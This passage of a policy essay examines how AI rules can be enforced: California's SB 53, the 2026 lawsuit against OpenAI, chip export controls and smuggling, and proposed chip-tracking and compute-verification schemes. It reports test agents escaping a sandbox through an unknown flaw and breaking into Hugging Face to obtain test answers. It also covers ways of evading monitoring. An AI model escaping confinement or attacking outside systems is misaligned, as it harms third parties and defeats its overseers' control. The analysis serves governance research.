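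Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of the risks from using their models internally, but the public cannot see these summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has a reason to do fewer or worse assessments if its duty to report applies only when it carries one out and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

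### A break-in that nobody had to report

California's law had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. They had confined the AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to OpenAI's test. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

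OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July, but SB 53 probably did not require it to. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet parts of this definition but doubted it met them all. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Anthropic and Meta later disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and SB 53 did not cover those either.

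California's legislators had named cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers that concerned them, but the first prominent case still fell outside their definition, which New York and Illinois have copied. This gives some support to the old argument that lawmakers cannot write a good rule in advance. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often cannot know whether an incident shows a higher risk until they have the information a report would contain. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone comes to harm, and let an agency adjust the details as people learn more.

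OpenAI also asked California in August to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack but would miss an agent that took over only OpenAI's own computers. A general duty to report losses of control would be less likely to miss new kinds of accident.

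Even a perfect definition would not have produced an early report. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Developers can report only what they notice, so a reporting law depends on how well they monitor their own systems.

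Outside auditors could check this. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Without such a law, OpenAI chose what outside investigators could examine. Mission Local reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. California has since adopted what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An audit is more intrusive for the company than a report, but it does not require monitoring people's personal computers.

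### What the courts can add

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These laws apply to businesses of all kinds, so he did not need SB 53 to act. He had already opened an investigation and, in September, served the company with a subpoena. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

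The investigation has produced information that the reporting rules did not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. An authority can therefore struggle to find out what happened at a company even when it knows which company to question.

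Fines alone are unlikely to change a frontier developer's behaviour. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though it could be much larger if the court counted every person the company misled. Even the $1 million maximum under SB 53 is about ten minutes of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is more serious, at $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. The most important part of the California case is probably the request for a court order, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

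The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. This obstacle to regulation is political and unrelated to whether officials can detect violations.

### Export controls as a test of tracking chips

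Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials decide who may buy the chips but do not track each one after the sale, and the rules do not cover sales within the United States. Licensing is more intrusive than asking developers for reports, but much less intrusive than tracking every chip.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering case by case whether to license exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. It had normally refused such licences. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance. The buyer must have procedures for identifying its own customers, so that prohibited users can't rent the computing power over the internet. The exporter must show that the sales will not leave American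 customers short, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what American customers receive.

These conditions help officials check what is being exported and who is supposed to use it, but not where a chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location, and would make exporters tell the government if they learned that chips had been diverted. Officials could then discover that a chip sold to Malaysia was in China without seeing what it was computing. The requirement would apply to future exports, so it would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

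Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Researchers have to infer such numbers from trade statistics, sellers' advertisements and interviews with people in the business.

How much a leak of 140,000 chips matters depends on the purpose of the controls. It is less than 1 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed by January 2026, so it does little damage if the aim is to keep most of the world's compute out of China. But 140,000 H100s in one place, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, and even 10,000 could do it in under ten months. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers,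 which makes such a run harder, but controls meant to prevent even one such run would need far better enforcement.

Investigators have found smugglers through ordinary police work. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors described false shipping papers, payments from China and workers who replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged the group set out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors.

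The dummy servers show that inspectors who only count machines can be deceived. An inspector who asked each machine to perform a calculation would have been harder to fool. The United States has also spent little on enforcement. According to the same think tank, the responsible bureau had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The smuggling so far therefore reflects a poorly staffed system, and a better one might prevent considerably more of it. It would still have to deal with buyers willing to pay high prices and governments that may not want to help.

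### Visible companies and hidden projects

Existing laws work on companies that want to do business openly, because these companies need customers, investors, staff and a steady supply of chips, and a government can threaten their access to all of these. This is why Bonta can sue OpenAI and why the European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. The early writers were wrong if they meant that no rule could be enforced without watching everyone.

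But none of these laws would stop a capable developer determined to train a dangerous model. Under California's SB 53, a company could publish its framework, report that its new model was extremely dangerous and carry on training. State officials could sue if it lied or broke its own promises, but the law gives them no power to order a halt. New York's legislators dropped their ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have applied only after training. The EU can take a model off the market, but a developer can still train one and use it privately outside the EU.

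The laws also exempt some powerful developers. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful US government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Secret government projects are among the hardest for outsiders to regulate.

Existing laws also miss some developers abroad. The AI Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but not those that stay out of the European market. A company with no staff or property in Europe may also ignore a fine. Export controls can make a foreign company's training runs slower and more expensive, but they do not regulate what it does with the chips it has. Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can download large numbers of AI models, many of them from overseas.

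These gaps matter little for a law meant to inform the public, but a law meant to prevent a catastrophe can fail if a single capable developer escapes it. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that governments can regulate visible companies, but it is of very little use for judging whether they could prevent every violation.

As methods improve, a smaller share of dangerous models may come from visible companies. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about nine times the compute of California's threshold. If the compute needed to match its abilities falls by a factor of three each year, a new model could do so while staying below California's threshold in about two years, and below the EU's in about four. The European Commission can classify a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to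 update SB 53's definitions, and the legislature acknowledged in that law that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new laws might then be needed. Lower thresholds would also cover some developers that officials would have trouble finding.

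## How would a regime that tracks AI chips work?

An authority can also track AI chips to find developers who do not report themselves. No government does this yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how a full tracking system could work. They usually imagine it as part of an agreement between the United States and China, which together have just over four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

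### Three designs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods one government could use to check on another. It considers three things a government might want to know about a rival: where its AI chips are, whether a known data centre is carrying out a large training run, and whether a model the rival offers for testing is the one it really uses. It assumes that both governments want an agreement to work, but that either might use all the resources of a state to cheat.

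Scher later helped write the draft agreement that would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would start well below the current frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 FLOP limit, and training GPT-6 Astra took roughly 940 times that limit.

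The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI development instead of halting it. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The United States and China would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would push ahead in the early 2030s and pause mid-decade, when AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people. They would then use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

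| | Scher and Thiergart | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Survey what governments could check | Halt development, for decades if necessary | Slow development until about 2040 |
| Limit on AI | An agreed cap on training compute, as an example | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22 | A shared ceiling on capabilities that rises over time |
| Chips outside monitoring | Even fairly small data centres may need monitoring | Up to 16 H100-equivalents in one place | About 1.5 per cent would probably escape |
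| Response to a violation | Outside the survey's scope | Diplomacy and sanctions, then other ways to disrupt the project | Either country can halt the chips |
| Readiness | Inspections now, most other methods after years of research | Inspectors at first, devices on chips later | Monitoring technology in one to two years |

### From the factory to the data centre

Chips are easiest to track at the factory. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations advisers, so inspectors at a few plants could record nearly all new ones. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each country could send auditors to check. Buyers would also have to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling a chip, according to Astral Codex Ten.

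With these records, inspectors can check that the number of chips made, minus the number scrapped, equals the number they can find. If a company bought 50,000 chips and can show only 45,000, it has to explain where the other 5,000 went.

Existing chips are harder to count, because nobody kept such records when they were made and sold. The AI Futures Project would trace them through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Scher and colleagues would add compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding something. Small errors would also matter. If the world has about 44 million H100-equivalents, as the figures from August 2026 imply, a 1.5 per cent error is 660,000 of them.

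Owners would then move their chips into declared data centres, which Plan A calls "whitesites". Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, write that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that companies could declare. But "large" must include many ordinary sites, because the 60 or so biggest held only 27 per cent of the world's compute in August. If the other 32 million H100-equivalents were in groups of 10,000, inspectors would have another 3,200 sites to visit.

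Inspectors could count chips and install security cameras to make sure the chips stay where their owners say they are. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. But a country would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which it may not want to do if the same buildings are also used for military work.

A chip could also prove its location remotely. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. This reveals only a rough location, and it fails if someone extracts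 the key and uses it in another device. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

### Checking what the chips compute

The chips in a data centre can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next, so inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing. Measuring their electricity use is unlikely to be enough, because a government could try to disguise a training run as ordinary work. Scher and Thiergart discuss several stronger methods.

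One option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In one proposal, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The group can still run a finished model, because the text it sends and receives contains little data, but it can't contribute efficiently to a large training run, which needs far more communication.

Suppose the outside link carries 10 megabytes per second, enough to send text to tens of thousands of people at once. A full set of adjustments to the weights of a trillion-weight model, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the company's code. The method would weaken if researchers found better ways to compress the adjustments, and it is awkward for services that produce video, which need much faster links.

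The operator can also log everything its chips compute, so that inspectors can repeat a small random sample of the work. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design. The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose, so it can't correct the false ones afterwards.

A small sample can be enough because a large training run would require a huge number of false entries. Suppose the log has one entry per chip per minute. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, so the operator would have to falsify about 42 million entries. If inspectors check a fraction *f* of all entries and *k* entries are false, the chance that they miss every false one is:

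(1 − f)^k

If inspectors check one entry in 10 million, the chance of missing all 42 million false entries is about 1.5 per cent, and if they check one in a million, it is practically zero. This calculation assumes that the log covers every chip and that repeating the work always exposes a false entry.

Agreeing on a computer to run the checks is harder. It would handle customers' data and the company's methods, so the operator must be sure it won't leak them, and the inspectors must be sure the operator hasn't tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". MIRI's design would cut the checking computers off from outside networks, monitor them physically and repeat the calculations on several different kinds of machine.

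Honest operators will also sometimes fail a check because of a technical fault. A data centre with 100,000 chips would make 144 million log entries a day, so inspectors who sampled one in a million would check 144 a day. If one honest entry in a thousand failed, they would get a false alarm about once a week. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a deliberate violation. The two sides would need to test the system for common errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate alarms.

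A more ambitious method is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the log, or control which other chips it can connect to. A sealed case could destroy the chip if someone tried to tamper with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

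Similar hardware would help a government test a rival's model without copying it. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, and inspectors could check that the model inside is the same one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist a determined state. Even with secure chips, inspectors couldn't check many important properties of AI systems, because researchers still don't know how to test for them.

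Plan A would also let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time, eventually through cryptographic software in each data centre. If the software isn't ready when the agreement begins, the two countries would start with cruder switches. Halting the chips could stop a forbidden training run before it finished, which inspection alone can't do. But either government could also shut down the other's hospitals and banks if they relied on those chips, so both would have to be confident that nobody would misuse the power or steal it.

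### Finding undeclared sites

These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Someone also has to look for data centres that a country or company has not declared.

Satellites and power records can help to reveal the largest sites, but public information is very incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems, assembled from public sources, and estimates that it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Most of the missing capacity was probably undocumented rather than deliberately hidden, and intelligence agencies can see much more than the public can. But a regime that relied on spotting large buildings would still have to find a lot that public sources miss.

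Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. A developer who splits a training run among many small sites may avoid attention, but still needs the same number of chips. If inspectors know that 20,000 chips are missing, they can start investigating before they have a suspected location.

People who work on a secret project can expose it too. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work, partly because they can reveal things no instrument can measure, such as the purpose of a training run. The United Nations advisers also want legal protection for employees who speak up. Such protection helps most in a country with independent courts. An engineer in an authoritarian state would probably have to leave the country first, so foreign governments might need to offer asylum.

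### How much of this exists?

Governments could begin with inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that officials could work alongside employees at AI companies and data centres, examine the equipment and question people about their work. Unapproved training would then be about as hard to hide as an unauthorised take-off from an airport with a control tower. This is plausible for a declared site where inspectors can go anywhere, but a rival government's inspectors would learn a great deal about the companies, and perhaps the armed forces, that use the site.

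Most of the technology that would limit what inspectors see is still under development. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they described needed years of research. Baker and colleagues (2025), in a report on verifying international AI agreements, found that many of the necessary tools did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought governments could have a working system for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

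Some engineers have started building prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the hardware company is making, which records the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the computations. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. These experiments are useful, but a rack holds at most a few dozen such chips, and a frontier training run uses hundreds of thousands.

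Few people work on these problems, and the field is short of both talent and money, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Public money could help considerably, since the hardware is cheap compared with the data centres it would monitor. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of less than $10 billion, or roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

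Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to develop. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the whole system could be ready so soon. He points out that the plan's own assessment lists essential work on inspections, information leaks and large-scale monitoring that researchers have not started or are not on track to finish. In the scenario, the two countries go from early prototypes to checking nearly all the world's AI compute in about three years.

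One to two years may be realistic for a basic version of the hardware, but it seems optimistic for one that has to withstand attacks by Chinese and American intelligence agencies. The delay matters less if the two countries accept intrusive inspections in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access to a building can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. So how soon a regime could start depends mostly on how much access the two governments are willing to give each other.

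### What could a violator do with hidden chips?

Suppose the accounting works as well as the AI Futures Project expects, and China secretly keeps 1.5 per cent of its AI compute. China has about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 10 per cent of the world's total, so it would be hiding about 66,000. If the United States hid the same share of its much larger stock, it would be hiding about 475,000.

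| | China hides 1.5% | United States hides 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden H100-equivalents | 66,000 | 475,000 |
| Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | 11 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | 6 weeks | 6 days |
| Time to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run | 14 months | 8 weeks |
| Power if all the chips were H100s | 92 megawatts | 665 megawatts |

These times assume that one project gets all the hidden chips and runs them at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Other countries would have a good chance of noticing the power use if the chips were all in one place, while scattering them would make training take longer because the connections would be slower. The table also uses 2026 chip counts, and both countries will have many more chips by the time an agreement could begin. Even so, hiding a small percentage of chips would clearly be enough for a serious AI project, and if both countries hid the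 same percentage, the United States would have about seven times as much hidden compute as China.

The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it expects the declared projects to stay far ahead. China would have about 66 chips in declared data centres for every one it hid. Companies in other countries would also be developing better AI under the shared ceiling. According to Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project that relied on smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

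The group's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage depends on how fast algorithms improve. Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, so a secret project could use them without doing the research. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, China's hidden chips could match Astra in about five months after one year of this progress, and in six or seven weeks after two years. The declared projects would benefit from the same algorithms, so the secret one might never catch up, but it could still reach a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a biological weapon.

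A hidden project would be more of a threat to Scher and colleagues' agreement. When everyone else has stopped, even a slow secret project will eventually take the lead. With 66,000 H100-equivalents, it could exceed the agreement's training limit in half a day. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so a hidden stock would remain dangerous even if factories made many more monitored chips.

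This explains why the proposed limit on unmonitored clusters is as low as 16 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. They could complete one of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so enforcing the lower threshold depends partly on the honesty of people with small clusters. Somebody could also combine a hundred clusters that are each within the limit and reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days, if the connections between them were fast enough. But 1,600 H100s would cost about $50 million, and inspectors with good sales records could notice that related buyers had bought that many.

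A country could also leave the agreement openly and take back its declared data centres. In theory, China could repeat Astra's run in about six days with its 4.4 million H100-equivalents, although no developer has linked that many chips. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might then have little time to respond. Destroying the existing chips and factories would force a violator to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding, but it would take away AI services people already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and enforcement.

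### Would the United States and China comply?

Many sceptics doubt that China would obey the rules even if other countries could catch it cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. The institute expects AI regulation to put the United States at a disadvantage, since American courts would make American companies comply.

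Vice President JD Vance has raised a similar worry. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, when an interviewer asked him whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. Diplomats call this the assurance dilemma. Two rivals may both prefer an agreement to a race, but neither will sign because it can't be sure the other will keep its word.

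Supporters of chip tracking reply that neither government has to trust the other's promises if it can inspect the data centres itself. The AI Futures Project tried to design an agreement that would work even if China cheated as much as it could. Inspection is a good answer to Vance's question, because American officials would find out quickly if China's declared data centres resumed forbidden training.

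Tracking chips only partly answers the National Institute for Public Policy, whose complaint is about enforcement. Other countries have often known that China was breaking a trade rule and still failed to change its behaviour. An AI agreement has one advantage here, because the injured side can respond without a court by resuming its own development. China would then be back in a race against a country with seven times as much compute. That threat is credible if China wants the agreement to continue, but it does nothing to make the world safer if both sides start racing again.

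Scher and colleagues would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions against a violator, then allow countries to disrupt its AI project by other means. These measures might work against a small state. Using force against China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear powers, so the two countries would probably have to rely on each other's interest in keeping the agreement.

As Friedman describes it, Plan A would also try to deter breaches by placing some data centres where the other side could easily destroy them. China would put some in Canada, and the United States would put some in Mongolia. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman thinks it could make a crisis more dangerous. A country's nuclear forces can survive a first strike and hit back, but these data centres would be valuable and exposed, which might tempt a government to seize or destroy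 them during a false alarm.

His more basic objection is that inspectors can tell whether a country is keeping its promises, but can't give it a reason to keep them when leaders, technology and the balance of power change. The two countries also want different things from an agreement. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept an enforced tie because it is currently losing the race, and Washington might refuse one for the same reason. Feith, a former US national security official, argued in testimony in June 2026 that compute is China's main weakness in AI and that American policy should preserve this advantage. Friedman writes that a deal that preserved it would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back.

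Plan A doesn't claim that success is likely. According to Friedman, the people who wrote it individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and they estimate about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2 to 8 per cent chance that an agreement is signed and works for a decade. Nearly all the pessimism is about politics, and better monitoring equipment would reduce only part of it.

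Other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody else did, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all control important parts of the chip supply chain, and Friedman expects them to demand something in return for their help. Inspection is easier because so few countries make the necessary equipment, but this also gives each of them more bargaining power.

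The United States and China began 2026 with no agreement of this kind, and their new dialogue on AI has more modest aims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. The Center for American Progress nevertheless urged the two countries to use their September meeting to gain time for safety work, and the Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

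Friedman would also start small, with countries notifying each other of large projects, allowing limited visits to civilian data centres and setting up crisis hotlines. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with similar transparency measures. They disagree with Friedman about where these steps should lead, but countries could learn from the visits how much a foreign inspector needs to see.

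## Would research and knowledge have to be policed too?

Tracking chips deals with the spread of computers, but the early writers also thought AI research was uncontrollable because programming knowledge was widespread. If a researcher finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, every limit on chips becomes weaker.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden drops in the compute needed for a given capability, as well as its steady decline. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could see a steady decline making a compute limit less effective, but might get no warning of a sudden drop. An approach different from today's neural networks might also need far less compute from the start. People learn from much less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that far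 more efficient methods exist.

### What MIRI's authors would ban

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to make a halt last. Their draft agreement would restrict four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- decentralised training that would work outside monitored sites
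- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on efficient chips would be restricted partly because a secret data centre that used less electricity would be easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal. An international office would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish.

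The boundary would be hard to draw, because a technique that halves the cost of training a model to read X-rays may do the same for a general-purpose model. The office could rule on such cases and change the categories as the field developed, but researchers would often not know in advance what was legal.

Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. Checking training runs is the least intrusive of these measures because it examines the run instead of the researcher.

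The number of people to watch depends on who could make a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. *Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, includes a guess that a ban on publishing clever new algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people and that the police would deal with the rest. The remaining 0.1 per cent would be five of the company researchers, 70 of the conference attendees, or 10,000 of 10 million people with basic knowledge.

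Supporters of the ban admit that it would not stop all research. *Why a research ban?* accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project, but not necessarily a few researchers trying a different approach on ordinary computers.

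### AI systems that do AI research

These head counts cover only human researchers. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to pace AI development. The signatories stated that the companies were close to fully automating AI research.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The team tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

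The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. In August, Epoch AI's independent tests still showed no recent acceleration, according to IFP. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but one year at one company is limited evidence for that conclusion.

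Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, tried to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, begins with the fact that a model's capability depends on both compute and methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

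speed of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI has made the researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive. Both figures are rough, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

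Automation makes expertise less scarce, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. At first this may help a regulator, since the copies run in data centres that inspectors can visit. But open-weight models have been only months behind the frontier, so people will probably be able to download comparable AI researchers before long. A small team with a few legal, unmonitored H100s could then get expert help it could never have hired, though it could not run thousands of copies as a large company could.

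This is a problem for MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. They considered the monitoring manageable because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing systems could contribute much to such research. METR's findings suggest that this is no longer true of the best models. An agreement signed now would therefore need to check what finished models were working on, as well as what companies were training.

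### Nuclear physics, cryptography and recombinant DNA

Governments and scientists have tried to restrict research before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret. A French team published anyway, but by 1940 American physicists were withholding important papers, including Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on scarce heavy water, so secrecy may have helped slow them down. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin. Spies passed details of the American bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949.

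The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only public information, and they produced a credible design within three years. In 1979 the government temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but this is due more to treaties and the difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium than to ignorance of how a bomb works.

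Secrecy in cryptography failed more completely. British intelligence had worked out the principles of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, by the mid-1970s. It kept them secret, but American academics discovered the idea independently and published it in 1976. The US government also classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The government relaxed its rules in 1996 and again in 2000, by which time online businesses depended on encryption. An AI method that worked well on home computers would probably be just as hard to contain.

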